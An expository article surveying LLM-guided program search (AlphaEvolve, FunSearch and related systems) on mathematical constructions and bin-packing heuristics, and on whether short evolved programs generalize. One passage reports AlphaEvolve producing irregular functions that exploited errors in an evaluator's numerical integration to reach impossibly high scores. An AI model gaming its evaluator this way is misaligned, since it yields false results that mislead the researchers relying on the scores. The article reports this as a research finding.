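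A program that works at every size isn't necessarily simple. For the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's first general construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyze. The researchers replaced these by hand with simpler surfaces and some random choices, which led to a better construction and a proof.

### A record on a 64 × 64 grid

The no-isosceles problem asks how many points of an n × n grid we can choose so that no three form an isosceles triangle. (Three equally spaced points on a line count as one.) The largest possible sets have 28 points for n = 16 and 56 for n = 32. This suggests 112 for n = 64, but other researchers had searched for months and reached only 110.

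Georgiev and colleagues used search mode, scoring results only on that one grid. They advised AlphaEvolve that the best sets probably have nearly four-fold symmetry, with two axes that may not cross exactly in the middle, and that most of the points probably lie near the edge. After a few days it found a set of 112 points. On the 100 × 100 grid it raised the record from 160 to 164, though they believe 164 is still not the best possible.

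The set did not lead to a construction for all n. It fits the guess that doubling the grid doubles the number of points, but it gives no method for building a set of 224 points on a 128 × 128 grid. It is also so small that a short program for it would not be strong evidence of structure. Storing the set directly takes about 740 bits, or 92 characters of text, and even a good general formula could easily be longer.

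An object found in search mode can still lead to a general result if people can see a pattern in it. The arithmetic Kakeya problem compares the uncertainty in different weighted sums of two random numbers, with a separate version for each choice of weights. After improving the bound for one version from 1.61226 to 1.668, the researchers asked for code to handle hundreds of versions together. The resulting probability distributions looked like bell curves on a grid, which led to a proof of how the best constant behaves across an infinite family of versions.

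### Patterns that break at other sizes

The sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid except for exactly one square in each row and each column. The simplest construction uses 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for n = 2025. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, which is 2,112 for n = 2025.

The prompt asked for a program that works for all n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for every perfect square. When the researchers ran one on other sizes, the results were inconsistent. The best construction for general n is slightly different, and finding it would not have improved the score.

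Testing many sizes doesn't always prevent this kind of error. In the sum-product problem, we choose a set of N whole numbers modulo a prime p, with N close to √p. We then count the different sums and the different products of pairs of its members, and try to keep the larger count small. Known constructions get this count down to about N^1.5. For p around a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better.

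Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the program's advantage would disappear at large sizes. The construction resembles an older one whose behavior depends on log log N, which grows very slowly. It is about 2.3 for the sets in this experiment, which have roughly 32,000 members, and would still be only 5.4 for a set with 10^100 members. No feasible test could have revealed the behavior at large sizes, so the researchers had to work it out from the code.

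### Short solutions that the search missed

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes failed to find objects with a short description. One problem compares the number of differences between members of a set with the number of sums. The best known lower bound, 1.2715, comes from the set of all points in N dimensions whose coordinates are non-negative whole numbers adding up to at most N/2. AlphaEvolve didn't find this set within a few hours, and reached only about 1.21.

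In another problem, the aim is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the known record until the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a compact, classical algebraic construction that it hadn't found on its own. It then improved the bound from 2.6571 to 2.6390.

The Erdős discrepancy problem shows that a structured solution can also fall far short of the best one. The task is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every d, the running total of every d-th term stays between −2 and 2. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve found a sequence of 200 terms before progress slowed. When the researchers suggested sequences that are multiplicative, or nearly so, it reached 380 in the same time. A multiplicative sequence has a compact description, because its values at primes and their powers determine all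 the others. But the longest multiplicative sequence that meets the condition has 344 terms, while the longest of any kind has 1,160.

AlphaEvolve also fell short of known results on packing larger numbers of squares into a square, and on placing points in a square so that no three form a small triangle. For polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, its results got worse as the degree increased. It found no counterexamples to several conjectures, including Sendov's conjecture about the zeros of polynomials, possibly because the conjectures are true.

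### What FunSearch learned from small grids

The most direct test of transfer between grid sizes also uses the no-isosceles problem. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) used their own version of FunSearch to evolve priority functions on small grids, then ran the same functions on larger ones. Each run lasted 30 minutes and used a small language model.

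All of the evolved functions did better than random priorities, even on grids much larger than any used for scoring. A function evolved only on the 9 × 9 grid built a set of 46 points on the 32 × 32 grid, well short of the maximum of 56. Its method therefore carried over to the larger grid only in part.

Most of what carried over was a preference for points near the edge. Three points form an isosceles triangle when a quadratic expression in the distances between their coordinates equals zero, which is less likely when the distances are large. Ellenberg and colleagues say that the idea hadn't occurred to them until they saw the output of machine searches. They also wrote a priority function by hand that prefers points far from the center. It beat random priorities too, but the function evolved on the 9 × 9 grid seemed to do slightly better.

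To find out whether there was more to learn, the researchers joined the opposite edges of the grid to form a torus, which has no boundary. The advantage over random priorities became much smaller but didn't disappear. They don't know what the functions had learned on the torus.

Scoring on several sizes helped on the torus but not on the ordinary grid. The ordinary-grid comparison is hard to interpret, however, because the researchers report only the best of the functions evolved on a single size, which could hide a benefit of using several sizes.

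Results also depended on how the skeleton used the priorities. When it started from a full grid and removed points in order of priority, random choices did better on average than evolved ones. In another variation, the researchers looked for the smallest sets to which no more points can be added. A function evolved on the 16 × 16 grid did much better for even n than for odd n. They recommend choosing test sizes that don't all lie in one arithmetic progression, since testing only even sizes would have hidden this weakness.

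### Records that are long lists of numbers

Suppose we choose a probability distribution on an interval of length 1/2, draw two numbers from it independently and add them. The first autocorrelation inequality concerns how low the peak of the sum's probability density can be. The density 1/√(2x + 1/2), for x between −1/4 and 1/4, gives a peak of π/2, or about 1.5708. Mathematicians once conjectured that no density gives a lower peak.

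It is not, and the functions that beat it are step functions, which have a constant height on each of n equal pieces. *EvoDuet* (2026), which describes a later program search, gives the score for heights h₁ to hₙ as

2n × max (h∗h)ₖ / (h₁ + … + hₙ)²,

where (h∗h)ₖ adds up the products of all pairs of heights whose positions sum to k, and the maximum is over k. One piece gives a score of 2. Two pieces with heights 2 and 1 give 4 × 4/9, or about 1.78. Ten pieces are already enough to beat the formula.

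In 2010 a step function brought the bound down to 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve later reached 1.5032. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's function has 600 pieces, so storing it at 10 bits per height takes about 6,000 bits. The one-line formula is only 4.5% worse, so a short description comes close to the record, and the list of 600 heights accounts for the rest of the improvement.

The growth is larger in the second autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how closely the density of the sum can resemble a flat block. Higher scores are better, and the limit is 1. AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962 with 50 pieces. Other researchers then improved on this, once with a function of 2,399 pieces, before AlphaEvolve reached 0.961 with 50,000. Georgiev and colleagues describe the 50,000-piece function as highly irregular and hard to plot, and they expect more pieces to raise the score further.

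Erdős's minimum overlap problem has a similar history, but the improvements are tiny. We choose a function f on the interval from −1 to 1, with values between 0 and 1 and a total area of 1, and slide it across its complement, 1 − f. The goal is to minimize the largest overlap. A constant function of height 1/2 gives a largest overlap of 0.5. AlphaEvolve, again in search mode, lowered the record from 0.380927 to 0.380924. A proved lower bound of 0.379005 means that no function can improve on this by more than about half a percent.

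Step functions have continued to set records in 2026. In January, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reported better step functions for both the overlap problem and the first autocorrelation inequality. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed these results for the paper, noted that no closed-form solution is known for either problem. By June, according to *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026), the company Together AI held both records, and its record for the overlap problem was another step function.

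The best evidence that these functions lack a pattern is that they look irregular and nobody has found a formula for them. The number of pieces doesn't prove it, since a sine wave cut into 50,000 pieces would also be a long list. The programs that produced the functions don't provide an obvious short description either, because reproducing a function that way could require every routine in the chain and any random numbers it used. A short routine that runs for a long time can also produce an object with no visible pattern.

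A short description may still be found later. In another problem of this type, the goal is to make the smallest autocorrelation over all shifts from 0 to 1 as large as possible. A simple function related to the arcsine had given a lower bound of 0.37. Georgiev and colleagues attempted this problem first, before they had developed search mode. They let AlphaEvolve propose arbitrary functions, and it kept finding irregular ones that exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical integration and received impossibly high scores. In October 2026, *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* raised the bound with an explicit function, a proof and a short certificate that anyone can check. The paper doesn't claim that the function is optimal, so a long list of heights might still beat it.

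When the best function has a familiar formula, a language model can find it almost immediately. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, AlphaEvolve proposed the optimal function, a bell curve, within two iterations. An ordinary optimization method would have returned a table of values approximating it. But this is a textbook result, and the model probably recognized it. The researchers presented the Hardy–Littlewood inequality in a less familiar form and saw no sign that the model recognized it. AlphaEvolve didn't reach the known optimum for that problem.

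### When a short constructor has the advantage

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, suggest evolving functions that construct the object directly when the best solutions are highly symmetric, because such functions tend to be more concise. For problems with non-symmetric solutions, they recommend evolving search routines. They call this a hypothesis, and they didn't test it in their experiments removing or replacing five of the system's components.

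The experiments on other problems fit the hypothesis fairly well. Ellenberg and colleagues changed their skeleton so that the priority function covered only part of the grid, and the skeleton added each point together with its mirror images. The best sets on the grids used for scoring were:

| Grid | Largest set known at the time | Without symmetry | With symmetry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 × 16 | 28 | 26 | 28 |
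| 32 × 32 | 56 | 46 | 52 |
| 64 × 64 | 110 | 86 | 96 |

Symmetry also made all the functions they tried transfer better to other sizes, matching the best function evolved without it. Part of the benefit is that symmetry saves computation, since a run without it also reached 96 on the 64 × 64 grid when given more computation.

People imposed the symmetry in these runs, as they did in FunSearch's later searches for admissible sets. Search mode doesn't reliably produce symmetry. AlphaEvolve set a record for packing hexagons into a larger hexagon, but Johann Schellhorn, who refined the packings, pointed out that it hadn't made the final arrangement completely symmetric.

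Scoring a program at many sizes also tends to produce compact results, provided that the sizes don't share some special feature, as the perfect squares did. Separate tables for each size soon become longer than a general rule. Georgiev and colleagues also found that it helped to show the language model fewer examples. To get readable programs that work over a wide range of n, they showed it the best previous solutions only for small n. They think this encourages more fundamental ideas, though they don't report a controlled comparison.

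Limits on running time matter because a program that has time to search needs a formula less. When the researchers used search mode to spread points as far apart as possible on a sphere, the programs often listed special cases for small numbers of points and then ran an optimization routine. Longer time limits could make these routines long or obscure. The researchers got simpler routines by shortening the search or asking for shorter code. Their general programs for electrons on a sphere also kept a few optimization steps, which made the programs hard to analyze for large numbers of electrons.

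A time limit rules out more programs when they are scored at large sizes. For p = 1,009, the Kakeya set described above has about 258 million points. A program that follows the formula can list them directly, but one that adjusts points by trial and error would have time for very few attempts.

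## Packing rules: evolved code against shorter rules

Bin packing is a more ordinary test of program search than cap sets, and researchers have had good short rules for comparison since the 1970s. FunSearch's rules clearly beat the classic ones on the kind of data FunSearch evolved them on. But a rule with only two adjustable numbers does slightly better on that data, and a classic rule does best on most other data.

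### Online bin packing

The task is to pack items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and the program must place each one without knowing what comes next. First Fit uses the first bin that has room, in the order the bins were opened. Best Fit uses the fullest bin that has room. Suppose the capacity is 150, the first bin has 80 units left, the second has 62, and an item of size 50 arrives. First Fit chooses the first bin, while Best Fit chooses the second and leaves a gap of 12.

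FunSearch starts from Best Fit and evolves the priority function that ranks the bins. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one rule on 20 random lists of 120 items, with sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and a bin capacity of 150. These lists resemble the smallest of four standard test sets, OR1 to OR4. They evolved another rule on five lists of 5,000 items, with a bin capacity of 100 and sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution and clustered around 40. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) call these rules c12 and c14.

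The table shows the percentage by which each rule's bin count exceeded a lower bound on the number of bins needed. The FunSearch column shows c12 for the OR sets and c14 for the Weibull sets.

| Test set | Items per list | First Fit | Best Fit | FunSearch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OR1 | 120 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.74 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
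| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.20 | 3.90 | 0.32 |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

An OR4 list needs about 400 bins, so c12 saves roughly ten bins compared with Best Fit. The longest Weibull lists need about 40,000 bins. On these, Best Fit uses about 1,500 more than the lower bound, and c14 uses only about a dozen more.

FunSearch scored c12 only on lists of 120 items, so its growing lead on longer lists is transfer. But rules that score the same on short lists can transfer differently. In *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants*, Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2025) tried their own version of FunSearch on the same task. Their best rule tied with c12 on OR1, with an excess of 5.30%, but its excess on OR4 was 3.92%, against 2.47% for c12.

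### The same rules on other data

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets. Best Fit had the lowest average excess overall, using 5.85% more bins than the lower bound, and came first or tied for first on all but two datasets. c12 ranked second. c14 was worst on every dataset, with an average excess of 113%.

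c14 came last even on a dataset with Weibull-distributed sizes, though the distribution had different parameters from the one it evolved on. The best rule on that dataset was also an evolved one. It came from the language-model system Evolution of Heuristics, in a version that searches only through code.

The good overall rank of c12 is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. All the numbers in c12 concern gaps of 21 units or less. Some datasets have capacities of 10,000 or more. Such small gaps are rare in them, so c12 makes almost the same choices as First Fit.

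### Eleven branches and two thresholds

The function c12 is a list of 11 if-then branches. It looks only at the gap that would remain in a bin after adding the item:

| Gap | Priority |
|---|---:|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 (three branches) | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available, and no item is larger than 100, so there is always a bin with a priority of at least 0.99. The rule therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21, and the function's ranking of those gaps has no effect. As Herrmann and Pallez point out, five of the branches are unnecessary. Deleting them shortens the function from about 550 characters to 310 without changing any decisions.

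The remaining logic is close to a rule with two thresholds. If placing the item in some bin would leave a gap of 7 or less, the rule picks the bin with the smallest gap. Otherwise, it picks the first bin where the gap would be more than 21. Herrmann and Pallez tested this simplified rule on 1,000 lists of 500 items. It used as many bins as c12 on 68.8% of the lists and never differed by more than one bin.

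The rule works because no item is smaller than 20, so nothing can fill a gap smaller than that. In the example above, Best Fit wastes 12 units for good, while c12 puts the item in the bin with 80 units left. It keeps the other bin for an item of size 55 to 62, which would fit tightly. This helps only if enough items are still to come. On lists of fewer than 90 items, Best Fit does better than c12 on average.

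### A threshold that isn't in the code

The function c14 is much shorter than c12, at about 200 characters. For an item of size s and a bin with b units left out of a capacity of c, it calculates

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.

It then makes this score negative unless the item fills the bin exactly. Finally, it subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score, so reordering the list can change how a bin ranks.

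Herrmann and Pallez couldn't work out from the code what the last step does, so they ran experiments comparing c14 with Worst Fit, which puts each item in the emptiest bin already in use that has room. Over 50,000 items, the two rules usually agreed when both chose a bin already in use. But c14 often opened a new bin when Worst Fit did not, mostly when Worst Fit would have left a gap of less than about 20.

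In rough terms, then, c14 puts an item in a bin that it fits exactly, if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the emptiest bin already in use, provided that this would leave a gap of more than about 20. If there is no such bin, it opens a new one. The threshold, which Herrmann and Pallez put at 21, appears nowhere in the code. Their description is only approximate, and c14 departs from it noticeably more often than c12 departs from the two-threshold description of it.

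### A shorter rule that does slightly better

Both evolved rules avoid gaps that are too small to fill but large enough to matter. Herrmann and Pallez turned this into a family of rules with two parameters, a and b:

1. If some bin would have a gap of at most a, use the tightest.
2. Otherwise, apply First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit to the bins that would have a gap of more than about b.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

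On the distribution c12 evolved on, the version with First Fit, a = 5 and b = 24 used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 2.71% fewer than Best Fit. On c14's distribution, the version with Worst Fit, a = 1 and b = 21 used 0.12% fewer bins than c14 and 3.39% fewer than Best Fit. The new rules are only slightly better than the evolved ones, but they are much easier to explain.

The family also did better than c12, c14 and the classic rules on several other uniform and Weibull distributions. However, Herrmann and Pallez chose a and b separately for each distribution, while c12 and c14 kept their original numbers. The comparison therefore shows that the two-parameter form is easy to adapt, but not that any one rule of this form works everywhere. Herrmann and Pallez say that a version with fixed parameters is as specialized as the evolved rules. A fairer test would retune the numbers in c12 or rerun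 FunSearch for each distribution.

Such a test would be expensive to run with FunSearch. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 per FunSearch experiment, whereas Herrmann and Pallez ran all their experiments, including tuning, within minutes on a laptop.

Sim and colleagues retuned the numbers in several evolved rules, but only on five new lists from each rule's original distribution. The retuned c12 was worse than the original, with an excess of 5.16% on OR4 instead of 2.47%. Both versions had the same form and almost the same length, so nearly all of c12's advantage on long lists must come from its threshold values.

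### What the lengths show

The First Fit version of the two-parameter rule takes two lines of Python:

```
gap = bins - item
return np.where(gap <= 5, 200 - gap, gap >= 24)
```

The shorter rule is about 70 characters long and performs better than c12, the 550-character program at which FunSearch stopped. FunSearch mildly favors shorter code, but only among programs with identical scores. It could have favored a version of c12 without the five unnecessary branches, but only if the language model had proposed one.

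The two-line rule would have needed a better score to replace c12. We don't know whether it had one on FunSearch's lists of 120 items, because Herrmann and Pallez report its advantage but give no results for lists of that length.

Whether c14 is shorter than the Worst Fit version depends on how one writes the code. As Herrmann and Pallez print it, the Worst Fit version takes about 250 characters, which is longer than c14. A more compact version with the same behavior takes about 100. A character count gives only an upper limit on a rule's description length, and that limit can easily be off by a factor of two. Someone who picked the shorter of the two published functions would have chosen c14, which nobody could explain without experiments.

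### Readable code and predictable behavior

Anyone who knows Python can read c14 and, given a list of bins, calculate where the next item will go. It is much harder to see from the code that the rule avoids gaps of less than about 20. Herrmann and Pallez borrow a definition from Been Kim and colleagues, who call a method interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. By this standard, c12 is fairly interpretable and c14 is not.

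Herrmann and Pallez also ask whether someone reading a rule's code could have predicted that it would beat Best Fit. They say no for c14 and for the main rule from Evolution of Heuristics, even though that system evolves a plain-language description alongside each program. The Evolution of Heuristics rule combines an exponential, a square root and a bonus for gaps more than three times the size of the item.

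A shorter program can be harder to understand than a longer one that resembles a familiar method. Saketos and colleagues evolved variants of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating something like the position of a moving object from noisy measurements. For one type of noise, the search that used a language model produced an ordinary Kalman filter with a few changes, such as multiplying the weight of each new measurement by 0.85. An expert can see that this program gives more weight to its own predictions than the standard filter does. A conventional search without a language model produced a shorter program from a handful of basic matrix operations, but they found it harder to interpret because it didn't resemble the filter.

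However, experts may not learn anything new from familiar code. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) describes a search for rules that guide automated planning. One of the best programs it found was FF, a well-known planning heuristic, although FF was not in the starting code. The paper concludes that the language models had memorized it.

### Did people learn from the evolved rules?

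An obvious reply to Herrmann and Pallez is that they found their simpler rules by studying evolved ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues recommend this process, in which researchers look for useful features in the solutions that the search produces. FunSearch's developers had already described half of the idea in 2023, when they noticed that several evolved rules chose the fullest bin only if the fit was very tight, and otherwise left more space.

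Herrmann and Pallez accept that their work resembles this process, and that it probably helped to know that a rule better than Best Fit existed. But they call this "informed exploration" rather than insight gained from the code, because they found the pattern by observing what the rules did. They could have studied a neural network or any other black box in the same way.

This answer is convincing for c14 but less so for c12, where the two thresholds are visible in the code and easy to turn into a general rule. It is also unclear how much people needed the help. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on these particular distributions, so the simple rule may have been missing from the literature only because nobody had looked for it.

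A clearer case of people learning from evolved code also comes from bin packing. *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used FunSearch to look for lists of items that Best Fit packs badly when they arrive in random order. The worst list previously known made Best Fit use 1.3 times the optimal number of bins on average. FunSearch found a list with a ratio of 1.497, in which most sizes were repeated. The researchers simplified it by hand into a pattern with two sizes, such as six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7, for bins of capacity 1.

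The best packing of these 13 items puts each size in its own bin and fills both bins completely. Best Fit achieves this only if the first six items are all the same size, which happens about once in 215 random orders. In every other order it mixes the sizes in the first bin, wastes some space and needs a third bin. The ratio is therefore just under 1.5 and approaches 1.5 as the two groups grow.

An ordinary search that directly adjusted the sizes reached 1.478, which is nearly as good. But its list had 13 different sizes and no visible pattern, so the researchers had nothing to generalize. This is good evidence that searching through programs can help people, although Nikoleit and colleagues report that some of FunSearch's programs relied on hard-coded numbers and offered little insight.

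### Tests in other domains

Recent tests outside bin packing don't consistently favor shorter programs. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs that use a language model's internal signals to estimate whether a factual claim is false. The prompt set a limit of three features. The open model gpt-oss-120B stayed within it, but Anthropic's Claude models typically used 10 to 30.

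The search scored programs on one dataset, and the researchers then tested them on that dataset and eight others. The longer programs from Claude generalized better, and the best of them combined 36 features. This comparison doesn't isolate length, because different models wrote the long and short programs. Among programs from the same model, longer ones scored consistently better only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Seleznyov and colleagues applied the evolved programs to a different task, many did worse than a baseline that uses only the probability of the text.

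*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), by contrast, found that shorter programs were more accurate. It used language models to write programs that predict what people and artificial agents will do next, and its method didn't reward short code. But the paper compares average length and accuracy as the number of candidate programs changes, so having more candidates to choose from may have made the programs both shorter and more accurate.

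A noisy evaluator can also make complicated programs look better than they are. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) examined programs that answer competition mathematics questions by calling a language model several times. The evolved programs lost more than 10% of accuracy between the questions used to select them and new ones. A hand-written program that asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer lost about 5%, and it did better than the evolved programs on the new questions. The selection scores came from so few trials that luck largely determined which programs were selected.

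*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predict how people and language models play a repeated game. The researchers wanted to understand the program they analyzed, so they chose the simplest one that still fitted the data well instead of the one that fitted best. They measured simplicity by Halstead effort, which depends on the number and variety of operations in the code rather than the number of characters.

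Another approach is to search for the principle first and write code only to test it. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, had a language model evolve short statements of strategy, turn each one into a program and score the result. They prove an upper bound on the expected loss. A principle can leave out details that matter, which adds one term to the bound, but it can also hold less information about the particular training cases, which reduces the term for overfitting.

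In the experiments, searching for principles usually gave better results than searching for code, and the principles usually transferred better. In one test, the researchers took what a search had learned about the travelling salesperson problem and gave it to a new search for delivery routes with 500 stops. With a tree-based search, compared with starting afresh, providing the old code widened the gap to the best known result from 9.0% to 10.9%, while providing the old principle narrowed it from 6.9% to 3.6%. With an evolutionary search, both made the results worse, but the code did so by much more, widening the gap from 12.1% to 25.5%, while the principle widened it from 6.7% to 8.5%.
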